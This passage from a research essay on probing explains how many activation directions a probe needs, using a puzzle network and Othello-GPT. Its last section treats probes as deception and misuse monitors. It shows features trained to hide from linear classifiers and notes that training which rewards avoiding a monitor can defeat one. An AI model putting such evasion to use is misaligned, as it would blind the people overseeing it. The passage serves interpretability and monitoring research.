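Weight decay is probably too weak to matter in a short run. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, the decay in AdamW, a variant of Adam, shrinks each weight by 1% over 1,000 steps. AdamW also doesn't exactly minimise the penalty derived above, because it applies the decay separately from the adaptive gradient step. Early stopping makes condensation through weight decay even less likely, because the validation score may peak before the units have turned.

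Zhu and colleagues trained probes on about 7,200 examples with 4,096 coordinates. Ignoring constant factors, they would need about 34,000 examples to meet the d·log d condition and about 570 billion to meet the d³·log d condition. Hewitt and Liang's 950,000 words, with roughly 1,000 coordinates, meet the first condition but not the second. These comparisons may be too pessimistic because real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have coordinates.

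| Choice | Expected effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller starting weights | Units share fewer directions | Digit images (Min and colleagues), synthetic data (Casper and colleagues) |
| Weight decay with long training | Cancelling pairs shrink and directions merge | One-dimensional regression and a small Transformer (Xu and colleagues) |
| More examples per coordinate | Fewer units follow noise | Synthetic data with 5 and 10 coordinates (Boursier and Flammarion) |
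| Adam instead of plain gradient descent | Uncertain | Synthetic data (Boursier and Flammarion, Casper and colleagues) |

None of the experiments in this table used a probe on a language model's activations, so applying their results to probes is an inference. The closest result on probes comes from Voita and Titov, whose probes kept far fewer units for real part-of-speech tags than for random ones. But their method, unlike weight decay, explicitly discarded units, and they counted units rather than directions.

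A researcher can check how far a probe's units turned during training by saving the starting weights and computing the cosine between each unit's starting and final directions. Cosines close to 1 mean that the units have barely turned and most of the directions in the weight matrix are left over from the random start. The researcher can then retrain the probe with starting weights a hundred times smaller, or for much longer with weight decay, to see whether it can make the same predictions with fewer directions.

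## What the probe's dimension says about the network it reads

When a probe depends on only two directions, the network may store the property only in those two, or it may store it in twenty, of which the probe needed two. The network may also make no use of the directions the probe reads. Researchers have examined two networks closely enough to compare a probe's directions with the network's own: a small text classifier built as a puzzle, and Othello-GPT, the language model that Li and colleagues trained on Othello moves.

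### The puzzle network

The text classifier comes from *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 competition run by BlueDot, an AI safety education organisation. It predicts eight yes-or-no features of a short text, such as whether the text mentions a food or contains a question. A ready-made sentence encoder, MiniLM, turns the text into 384 numbers, which a five-layer network then processes. A linear probe can read seven of the eight features from the output of one 64-neuron layer. BlueDot asked entrants to find the eighth, explain how the network represents it, and train a network with an even stranger representation.

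The eighth feature is whether the text mentions a country. The entrant who won second place trained a linear probe ten times. The probe identified the other seven features with 97% to 100% accuracy, but got country right only about 44.5% of the time, no better than guessing. The full network got country right 96.4% of the time, so the information had to pass through this layer.

The same entrant found how the linear version was lost. Before the layer applies its ReLU, 53 of the 64 neurons have negative values on nearly every text, and a linear probe could read country from those 53 values with 98.1% accuracy. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which erases this version. The layer also held a second version, in which texts about countries lay closer to a central point than other texts did. Classifying by distance from that point was 93.1% accurate before the ReLU and 94.8% accurate after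 it. A linear probe on the values before the ReLU would have had an effective dimension of one, and its success would not have revealed the second version.

The entrant suspected that BlueDot had trained the network to defeat linear probes at this layer, so the puzzle shows that a network can represent a feature this way, but not how often ordinary networks do.

### One direction or two

The second-place entrant trained several probes to count the directions. One was trained with a penalty for every neuron it read, and the others were bottleneck probes that could read only a fixed number of learned directions.

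| Input to the probe | Accuracy on country |
|---|---|
| 1 direction | 94.7% |
| 2 directions | 97.3% |
| 7 neurons | 96.3% |
| All 64 neurons | 96.7% |

Seven neurons span at most seven directions, so the penalised probe gives only an upper limit. The bottleneck probes lower that limit to one direction with the tolerance of five percentage points that Hernandez and Andreas used, or two with a tolerance of one point. The two-direction probe can't have more information than the full one, so its slightly higher accuracy probably comes from noise or from having fewer weights to fit.

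The entrant plotted the texts on the two learned directions, after making the axes perpendicular and equally scaled. Texts that mention a country formed four blobs around the centre, and the other texts lay farther out. The angle around the centre was enough to identify food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but only 46.3% for country, because country depended on the distance from the centre.

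One direction classifies 94.7% of the texts correctly even though the layout is a bullseye, which suggests that the arrangement is closer to blobs at the corners of a square than to even circles. Suppose country texts lay evenly around a circle of radius 1 and an equal number of other texts lay evenly around a circle of radius 2. Along any single axis, a third of the outer circle would overlap with the inner one, so a probe reading only that axis could classify at most 83% of the texts correctly. Blobs at the corners of a square can avoid this overlap because, along an axis parallel to one of the sides, every text's distance from the middle is proportional to its distance from the centre.

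### Three descriptions of the same layer

Other entrants described the layer differently. One fitted a quadratic function to the layer's first eight principal components, which raised the AUC for country from 0.49 with a linear probe to 0.97. The eigenvalue largest in magnitude was negative and more than three times the size of the next, so the function mostly curved downwards along one axis. That axis had a cosine of 0.87 with the direction a linear probe used for food. The square of a text's projection onto the food direction alone predicted country with an AUC of 0.976. Food and country were almost perfectly independent in the data, so the network was not relying on a correlation between them.

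Another solution described country as an XOR with food. XOR (exclusive or) is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The solution projected the activations onto an axis that separates country from non-country texts when the food label is fixed, then reversed the sign for texts without food. A linear probe's accuracy rose from 43% to 93%.

The XOR and quadratic descriptions are compatible. Let s be the position along the food axis, with food texts on the positive side, and suppose that country texts lie at -1 and 1 and the others at -2 and 2. Country texts then have a lower s than the others among food texts, but a higher s among texts without food. Reversing the sign of s for texts without food gives |s|, and the quadratic account uses s². Both are smaller for country texts than for the others. The XOR solution's axis need not be exactly the food axis, but to the extent that the axes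 match, the two calculations distinguish country texts in the same way.

The entrant with the one-axis account had also checked whether country was an AND, OR or XOR of two other labels. It was not, as the best of 63 combinations matched country on 51.2% of texts. This doesn't contradict the XOR account, which concerns how the activations are arranged. Under that account, the way to read country from the activations reverses depending on the food label, and no third label is required.

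The results are hard to compare directly because the one-axis account reports AUC and the other two report accuracy. If the scores in each class followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.976 would correspond to about 92% accuracy. That is close to the 93% from the XOR solution and the 94.7% from the one-direction bottleneck probe. All three results suggest that a single axis recovers country for more than nine texts in ten. The case for a second direction comes only from the second-place solution, and the strongest evidence for it comes from the network itself.

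### Which directions the network uses

The second-place entrant calculated how the network's country output changes with each of the 64 activations, which requires neither a probe nor labels. Two dimensions accounted for 97.3% of the variation in these gradients. The entrant also placed activations at different positions across the bottleneck probe's plane, keeping the other 62 dimensions fixed. The network output "country" only inside an ellipse. If it had used only |s|, the region would have been a strip with parallel edges, so the network also uses the second direction, even though a probe can do fairly well without it.

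In the next layer, each of the 16 most important neurons for country is inactive on one side of a line across the plane and becomes more active farther out on the other side. The neurons face outwards in different directions around the centre, and their sum approximates the distance from it. This is a two-dimensional version of the distance readout ReLU(s) + ReLU(-s). If t is the position along a perpendicular axis, four neurons facing along the two axes give |s| + |t|, which is 41% larger on the diagonals than on the axes at the same distance. Sixteen evenly spaced neurons would reduce this variation to 2%. The network's neurons are unevenly spaced, which makes the boundary more like an ellipse than a circle. All 16 neurons use only the two dimensions of this plane, much as many units in a wide probe can share a few directions.

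The probe's plane and the network's plane were similar but not identical. The plane of the most accurate bottleneck probe had an overlap of 0.757 with the plane of the gradients, on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random planes score about 0.18. The random score matches √(2/64), which suggests the measure is a root-mean-square cosine. If so, a direction in one plane has on average 57% of its squared length in the other. The best training seeds gave overlaps of 0.68 to 0.76, but weaker ones gave about 0.33, which would be 11% of the squared length. The entrant concluded the weaker probes had found tilted views that contained only part of the signal.

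Some of the mismatch may be harmless. Because 53 neurons are zero on nearly every text, the probe's weights on them hardly affect its output, and training should leave those weights close to their random starting values. An ordinary comparison between planes still counts these weights. Weighting the comparison by the covariance of the activations, as in the weighted cosine, would largely remove their effect.

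The entrant then changed each text's distance from the centre while keeping its angle and the other 62 dimensions fixed. Moving non-country texts inwards changed the network's country answer in 82.1% of cases, and moving country texts outwards changed it in 99.2%. The other seven answers changed in about 1% of cases. Replacing every text's position in the plane with the average position reduced accuracy on country to 50.1%, about what the network would score by always giving the same answer. Accuracy on the other features fell by at most about two percentage points.

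That last result is surprising for food and sentiment, which a probe can read from the plane with 98% accuracy. The network hardly needs the plane to identify them, so it must be able to get them from elsewhere. The same two directions contain information about three features, but the network depends on them for only one.

A network from another entrant gives a clearer example of information that a probe can read but the network doesn't use. The entrant reserved three dimensions for country and trained the network to place country texts on an inner sphere and other texts on an outer one. The radius separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.9998. But swapping typical country values for typical non-country values in these dimensions changed the network's country score by only 0.02, because the network was using the other 61 dimensions instead. After further training made the network rely on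 the spheres, the same swap changed the score by 3.1, but the AUC of the radius was almost unchanged at 0.9997.

### Othello-GPT and the choice of label

In the puzzle, the network itself reads country by its distance from a centre. In Othello-GPT, the need for a nonlinear probe came from the researchers' choice of label. Li and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear probes for tile colour and concluded that the representation was probably "nonlinear in an essential way". Their nonlinear probes also improved with more hidden units. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* tested the same network with both kinds of label. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

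| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A linear probe with three classes depends on two directions per tile, because only the differences between the three scores matter. The nonlinear colour probe is harder to interpret. As shown earlier, the single axis p + r can be enough to work out an occupied tile's colour. A probe that used only this axis would have an effective dimension of one, but the axis combines whose tile it is with whose turn it is, and the network need not use that combination anywhere.

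*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* uses gravity to illustrate the problem. Gravity depends on the square of the distance between two objects. A network that stores the squared distance represents it linearly but represents distance nonlinearly, and which of the two counts as the natural feature depends on the observer.

The puzzle may allow a similar change of label. Suppose the new label is whether a text mentions exactly one of food and country. Among food texts, the answer is yes for those farther out, at s = 2. Among the other texts, it is yes for those closer in, at s = -1. A higher s therefore means yes in both groups. If a linear probe can also read food from a direction outside the plane, it can subtract the difference between the two groups and should then be able to predict the new label. The distance readout would still be real,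 because country would still be the label that the network was trained to predict.

Interventions did not show which description of Othello-GPT was better. Researchers changed a tile's colour in the network's activations and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without an intervention, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors per board, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones. Using gradients from the nonlinear probe reduced this to 0.12, and adding a single direction from the linear probe reduced it to 0.10. Researchers could therefore change the network's predictions as intended with either probe, even though one probe's labels didn't match how the network stored the board.

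The poor linear result for colours may not even show that the network keeps track of the board. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared probes with a "floor", which is the accuracy that a simple description of the input already allows. Knowing who placed each disc, but not which discs later flipped, was enough to predict the contents of a tile with 80% accuracy. The linear colour probe scored only 74% in that comparison. Garg also calculates how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

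share of headroom = (score - floor) / (ceiling - floor)

The ceiling is 100% because the moves determine the board. The linear colour probe scored -30%. A nonlinear colour probe recovered 45% with Garg's decoders, while the linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovered 92% above a floor of 81%. The "mine" and "theirs" label therefore gives much better evidence that the network computes which discs flipped.

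### Looking for other copies

A probe needs only one copy of the information, so its dimension can't show how many copies the network contains. To look for others, researchers can remove the probe's directions from the activations and train a new probe on what remains. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) did this after the fifth layer of Othello-GPT. Removing two directions per tile reduced the accuracy of retrained linear probes from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three equally common labels. The layer therefore had no second linear copy of the board.

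The retrained probes were linear, so this test couldn't detect a nonlinear copy of the information, like the one that remained in the puzzle after the ReLU erased the linear copy. A fuller test would also retrain a nonlinear probe. If either probe still succeeded, the researcher could remove its directions and repeat until accuracy fell to chance. The total number of directions removed is a better estimate than the first probe's effective dimension of how widely the network spreads the information.

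Adding up directions from separate probes doesn't show which parts of the representation the tiles share. Two directions for each of 64 tiles make 128, but the tiles all use the same three labels. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that separate linear probes can decode the board, but squares and colours are distinct concepts.

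A network may not use the information a probe reads, even when it holds a single clear copy of it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT. At the first layer, linear probes worked about as well on a one-layer model as on models with four or eight layers, but the one-layer model did not use the board state to choose its moves, though about 95% of them were legal. A four-layer model with one attention head per layer did use the board state.

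The full model doesn't always depend on a complete board either. In the second half of a game, it often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read every tile. Changing the board directions still controlled its moves at that stage, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an intervention. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* suggests that the network may have several ways to find legal moves, including simpler ones that work when few tiles are empty.

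### Repeating the count under other conditions

The puzzle shows why researchers should train a probe from several seeds. A researcher who tried only one might have found a plane with an overlap of 0.33 and concluded that the probe and the network used different information. Researchers should choose between seeds by held-out accuracy, as in the second-place solution, because choosing the plane closest to the gradients would exaggerate the agreement. If several seeds reach the same accuracy with the same number of directions but different planes, the number is more trustworthy than any particular plane. In such cases, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that fit equally well.

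A control task tests whether the probe could have succeeded without finding anything meaningful. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels and subtracts that score from the score on the real task; Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. Nadaf used shuffled labels with the 1,024-unit probes, counting an answer as correct if it was among the probe's ten best guesses. For the colours of objects, the probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on six language models, but the controls scored between 0.88 and 0.99. There are so few common colour words that a probe can do well by always guessing the same ones.

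A probe for the first letter of a word scored 0.91 on one of the Gemma models, while its control scored 0.35. Researchers measuring effective dimension should also repeat the count with arbitrary labels, as Hernandez and Andreas did.

An untrained network shows how much a probe can read without any learned structure. Méloux and colleagues trained a simple sentiment probe on a version of BERT with random weights, and it did better than chance on 300 sentences from film reviews. Baseline accuracy varies between studies. Li and colleagues got 71% to 73% with linear colour probes on an untrained Othello-GPT, whereas *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* reports only 34% to 37% for its random baseline. A baseline is therefore useful only when it has the same labels, data and training method as the probe it is compared with.

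Randomising part of a network can be more informative than randomising all of it. In the puzzle, MiniLM's sentence vectors probably contain country information already, so keeping MiniLM and randomising only the five layers after it would show whether training those layers created the bullseye. About 20 random copies are enough for a basic test, because if the real network's result is more extreme than all 20, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

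Méloux and colleagues also suggest rotating the activations at random. A rotation does not change how many directions a probe needs, because the probe's first layer can undo it, but it does mix the individual neurons together. A researcher could therefore test whether the seven neurons in the puzzle were special, or whether a probe could do as well with seven coordinates of the rotated activations.

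### How subspace interventions mislead

Changing activations along a probe's directions is the most direct test of whether the network uses those directions, but this can succeed even if the network normally ignores them. For example, a linear network might have three neurons and an input x that is either 1 or -1. The first two neurons equal x and the third is always zero. The output is the first neuron plus twice the third, so the network outputs x using only the first neuron.

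The table shows what happens when a researcher replaces parts of the activations for x = 1 with values from x = -1, or with averages over both inputs.

| What the researcher replaces | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Neuron 1, from x = -1 | (-1, 1, 0) | -1 |
| Neurons 2 and 3, from x = -1 | (1, -1, 0) | 1 |
| Position along (0, 1, 1), from x = -1 | (1, 0, -1) | -1 |
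| Position along (0, 1, 1), average | (1, 0.5, -0.5) | 0 |
| Neurons 2 and 3, average | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |

The direction (0, 1, 1) combines the second neuron, which contains information that the network ignores, with the third, which affects the output but never varies. Changing the position along this direction uses the information in the second neuron to switch on the third, so the output flips exactly as if the researcher had changed the first neuron. Replacing the position with its average also destroys the correct output, so this ablation doesn't expose the mistake. Replacing the second and third neurons completely exposes it, because the output stays the same.

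Researchers found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the kind of two-person sentences that Li and Janson used. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the output. In one feed-forward layer, swapping along a single direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by about 1.3 on its internal scale, while swapping the whole layer's activations increased it by about 0.4. They found an even stronger direction after giving the layer random weights. Méloux and colleagues cite this illusion as one way causal methods can produce false explanations.

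This matters for the puzzle because 53 of the layer's neurons are almost always zero, like the third neuron in the example. Moving a text within the probe's plane can switch some of them on or give them negative values, which a ReLU never outputs, so the flipped answers may come partly from neurons that play no role on real texts. A stricter experiment would hold the 53 neurons at their original values and change only the other 11. The XOR solution needs the same check because it also used distributed alignment search to show that its direction affected the network.

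The illusion probably does not explain the whole result, though. The network classifies unaltered texts correctly when almost all of those 53 neurons are inactive, so it must get country mainly from the other 11. The entrants also found country encoded after the ReLU only as distance from the centre.

### Low-dimensional probes as monitors

Some researchers hope to use probes to monitor a model's activations for signs of deception or misuse while it runs. A low effective dimension reduces the computation needed for this. On Mistral-7B, projecting an activation onto two directions takes 8,192 multiplications, compared with about a million for the first layer of a 256-unit probe. A low effective dimension also makes the monitor easier to inspect, because a person can plot the two coordinates and see where the boundary lies.

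The designer can't tell from the number of directions what shape that boundary should have. A linear monitor would miss country in the puzzle. The entrant with the one-axis account also trained a network to keep country in two reserved dimensions while hiding it from a linear classifier. In those dimensions, a linear probe's AUC was 0.52 and a nonlinear probe's was 0.97, much as in the original puzzle. But the layout was reversed, with country texts in two clumps and the others in a band between them. A monitor that classified texts near the centre as country texts would have been mostly wrong, even though the feature still occupied two dimensions.

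Training can also spread a feature over more directions. The second-place entrant built a network in which three other features select which of eight neurons stores the answer for country. The network can therefore store this answer in different neurons for two texts about countries. A linear probe on all 64 neurons reached 63.6% accuracy, while a quadratic probe reached about 99%. A low count in one version of a network therefore doesn't guarantee that the same monitor will work after further training, especially if that training rewards the network for avoiding the monitor.

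A monitor may also detect information that is obvious from the text. Garg re-examined probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. Their accuracy was 94% to 98%, but a classifier that counted short sequences of text in the conversation reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the results can't show whether the chatbot represents them. The activations may add little, so it is important to compare a monitor with a text classifier.

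Tests on new kinds of data are more informative. When Garg trained a text classifier on true and false statements about numbers and tested it on statements about translations, it did no better than chance. Published probes reached 97% on the same transfer, so they were using more than the wording. Poor results on new data are harder to interpret. In one of Garg's experiments, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 after the data changed, but the best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe was still recovering about the same share of the available information.

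If a monitor's plane overlaps only partly with the network's, a change in the activations during use may alter the monitor's reading without affecting the network's behaviour, or alter the behaviour without affecting the reading. Nadaf found a related problem when using the output layers of steered models to read their intermediate activations. Steering made Llama-3.1-8B name the right capital 88% of the time, but the answer was among the ten best guesses from intermediate layers at most 7.8% of the time. In an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, steering towards the colours of objects raised this top-ten rate from 1.2% to 91.8%. A trained probe might detect more than the output layer does, but a monitor that detects steering in one model may still miss it in another.
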